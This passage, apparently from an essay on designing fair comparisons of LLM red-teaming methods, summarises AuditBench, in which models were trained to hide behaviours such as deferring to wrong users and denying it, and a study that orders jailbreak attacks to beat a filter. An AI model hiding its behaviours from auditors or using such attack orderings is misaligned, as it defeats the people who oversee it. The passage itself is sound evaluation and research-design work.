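No published experiment appears to have compared popularity, expert curation, bounties and automation using the same budget on the same model. Mulla and colleagues compared manual and automated attacks, but the people in their records chose how much effort to make.

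The closest experiment compares automated methods with one another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models by training an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and to avoid admitting it when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. The researchers tested it with 13 sets of tools, running it 16 times with each set on each model. In each run, it could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses.

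| What the investigator could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus Petri conversations from ready-made seeds | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model writing varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |

When the investigator had the Petri conversations, it ran only about a third as many probes of its own. In half of the runs, it used those probes to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when it had only ordinary chat. Petri's seeds mostly deal with high-stakes sabotage, so someone else's list of risks seems to have drawn the investigator away from other subjects.

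Yet Petri was better for some behaviours. The investigator identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without it. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the figures were 37 with Petri and 60 without. Treating the runs as independent, we can work out what a tester with two runs should do:

| Two runs | Finds deference | Finds concern for animals | Average |
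|---|---|---|---|
| Both with chat only | 46.1% | 99.6% | 72.9% |
| Both with Petri | 87.1% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| One of each | 73.6% | 97.4% | 85.5% |

Someone who already has one chat-only run would gain more from adding a Petri run than from adding a second chat-only run, although Petri did worse overall.

These two behaviours show an unusually clear contrast. For other pairs, a single method could do better than the mix.

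The budgets weren't quite equal either. The limit of 25,000 tokens excluded tokens the tools produced, so the second model's work and the Petri conversations didn't count towards it. The gains also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares four ways of ordering the same 30 attacks when a tester can try only five for each harmful request. Putting the attacks with the best past record first worked on 77% of requests to GPT-5.2. When the researchers put a filter in front of the model, the same ordering worked on only 19%. A method that also used a language model's advice and learned from earlier attempts reached 34.6%. An attack's record against one defence may therefore be a poor guide to how well it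 will work against another.

Allowing five attempts each doesn't make the budgets equal, though. Without the filter, asking a model to rank the attacks raised success from 77% to 79%, but used about 11,900 tokens per request for ranking and 3,400 for the attacks themselves. Most of the ranking tokens were repeated text, which takes less computation to process, but a fair comparison has to include the computation used for ranking.

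### Designing a fair comparison

The difficulty grows when people take part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that contestants range from experts to beginners and that a human attempt costs far more than an automated one. The budget should therefore be set in money and cover all the evaluator's expenses, including prizes, staff time, computation and judging.

Suppose six teams use each of the four methods, with $20,000 per team. Each team can submit 50 findings to human judges, which costs $4,700 at $94 a verdict. The table shows one way to spend the remaining $15,300, at $120 an hour for staff and 87 cents for each answer and an AI judge's verdict on it.

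| Method | People | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 40 hours collecting and sorting public posts | 12,000 |
| Expert curation | 100 hours writing probes | 3,800 |
| Bounty | 24 rewards of $500 | 3,800 |
| Automated generation | 10 hours writing instructions | 16,200 |

The four budgets are equal only in what the evaluator spends. Forum users and unsuccessful bounty hunters work for nothing, which makes those two methods look cheap. The evaluator benefits from this free work, but it may disappear if the volunteers lose interest.

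The limit of 50 findings matters most for the automated teams. *AutoRedClaw* produced successful attacks for no more than 10 cents each, so a team could easily produce thousands and would have to choose which ones the judges see. Without the limit, either the judges would have more findings than they could handle or the automated teams would get far more judging than the others.

All the teams need the same model version, tools and brief. Feffer and colleagues found that changing the risk area named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. If the experts' brief mentioned self-harm and the bounty's didn't, the results would partly reflect that difference. Three of the six teams for each method could receive a list of risks and the other three an open invitation, to see how much the list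 matters.

### What to count

Attack success rates would be a bad way to choose among the four ways to spend the budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates are comparable only when they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A similar mismatch occurs when one team scores each attempt separately and another counts a success if any of 50 attempts works. An attack that works 2% of the time would score 2% for the first team and 64% for the second.

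It would be better to count the distinct failures each team finds, starting with those the organisers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with planted behaviours. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) used made-up secrets to measure what a limited number of queries misses.

The choice of planted failures could decide the result, because experts would probably do well on failures that experts had thought of. The organisers could take ten from forum posts, ten from specialists, ten from old bounty reports and ten from an AI model's suggestions. Some should appear only in languages other than English, and some only late in a long conversation. Suppose six teams use each method, and the number of failures found typically differs by about five out of 40 between teams using the same method. The averages for two methods would then have to differ by more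 than about six failures for the result to be clear.

Planted failures can't show which teams find problems that nobody has thought of, so the judges should also list the failures that weren't planted. The judges shouldn't know which team submitted a finding, and they should use fixed rules to decide whether two findings are the same failure.

The overlap between methods then gives an estimate of how many failures they all missed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations this way, by catching, marking and releasing animals, then counting how many marked ones they catch again. If one method finds 30 failures, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the methods found 38, so they missed about 12.

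This estimate assumes that the methods search independently, which they probably don't. Suppose the model has 100 failures, and half of them are on topics that neither method searches. The overlap among the other 50 could be the same, and the estimate would still be 50. The more the methods search the same topics, the fewer failures they will seem to have missed.

A random sample of real conversations would help to check this. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, build on a classic estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

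chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a kind nobody has seen is about 0.12%. The researchers' own method gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if testers check it after every conversation and stop when they like the result. The method needs a sample that matches real use or differs from it in a known way, so it wouldn't work on the bounty hunters' probes. It also needs a judge who recognises a failure on sight.

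Cebrian and colleagues' feedback loop would be easier to test. A supervisor or a company could take the reports it already gets, reply to a randomly chosen half of the people who send one, whatever the report is about, and count how many reports each person files over the next six months. If the people who got no reply file far fewer, the loop is real, and the counts would supply the missing rate.
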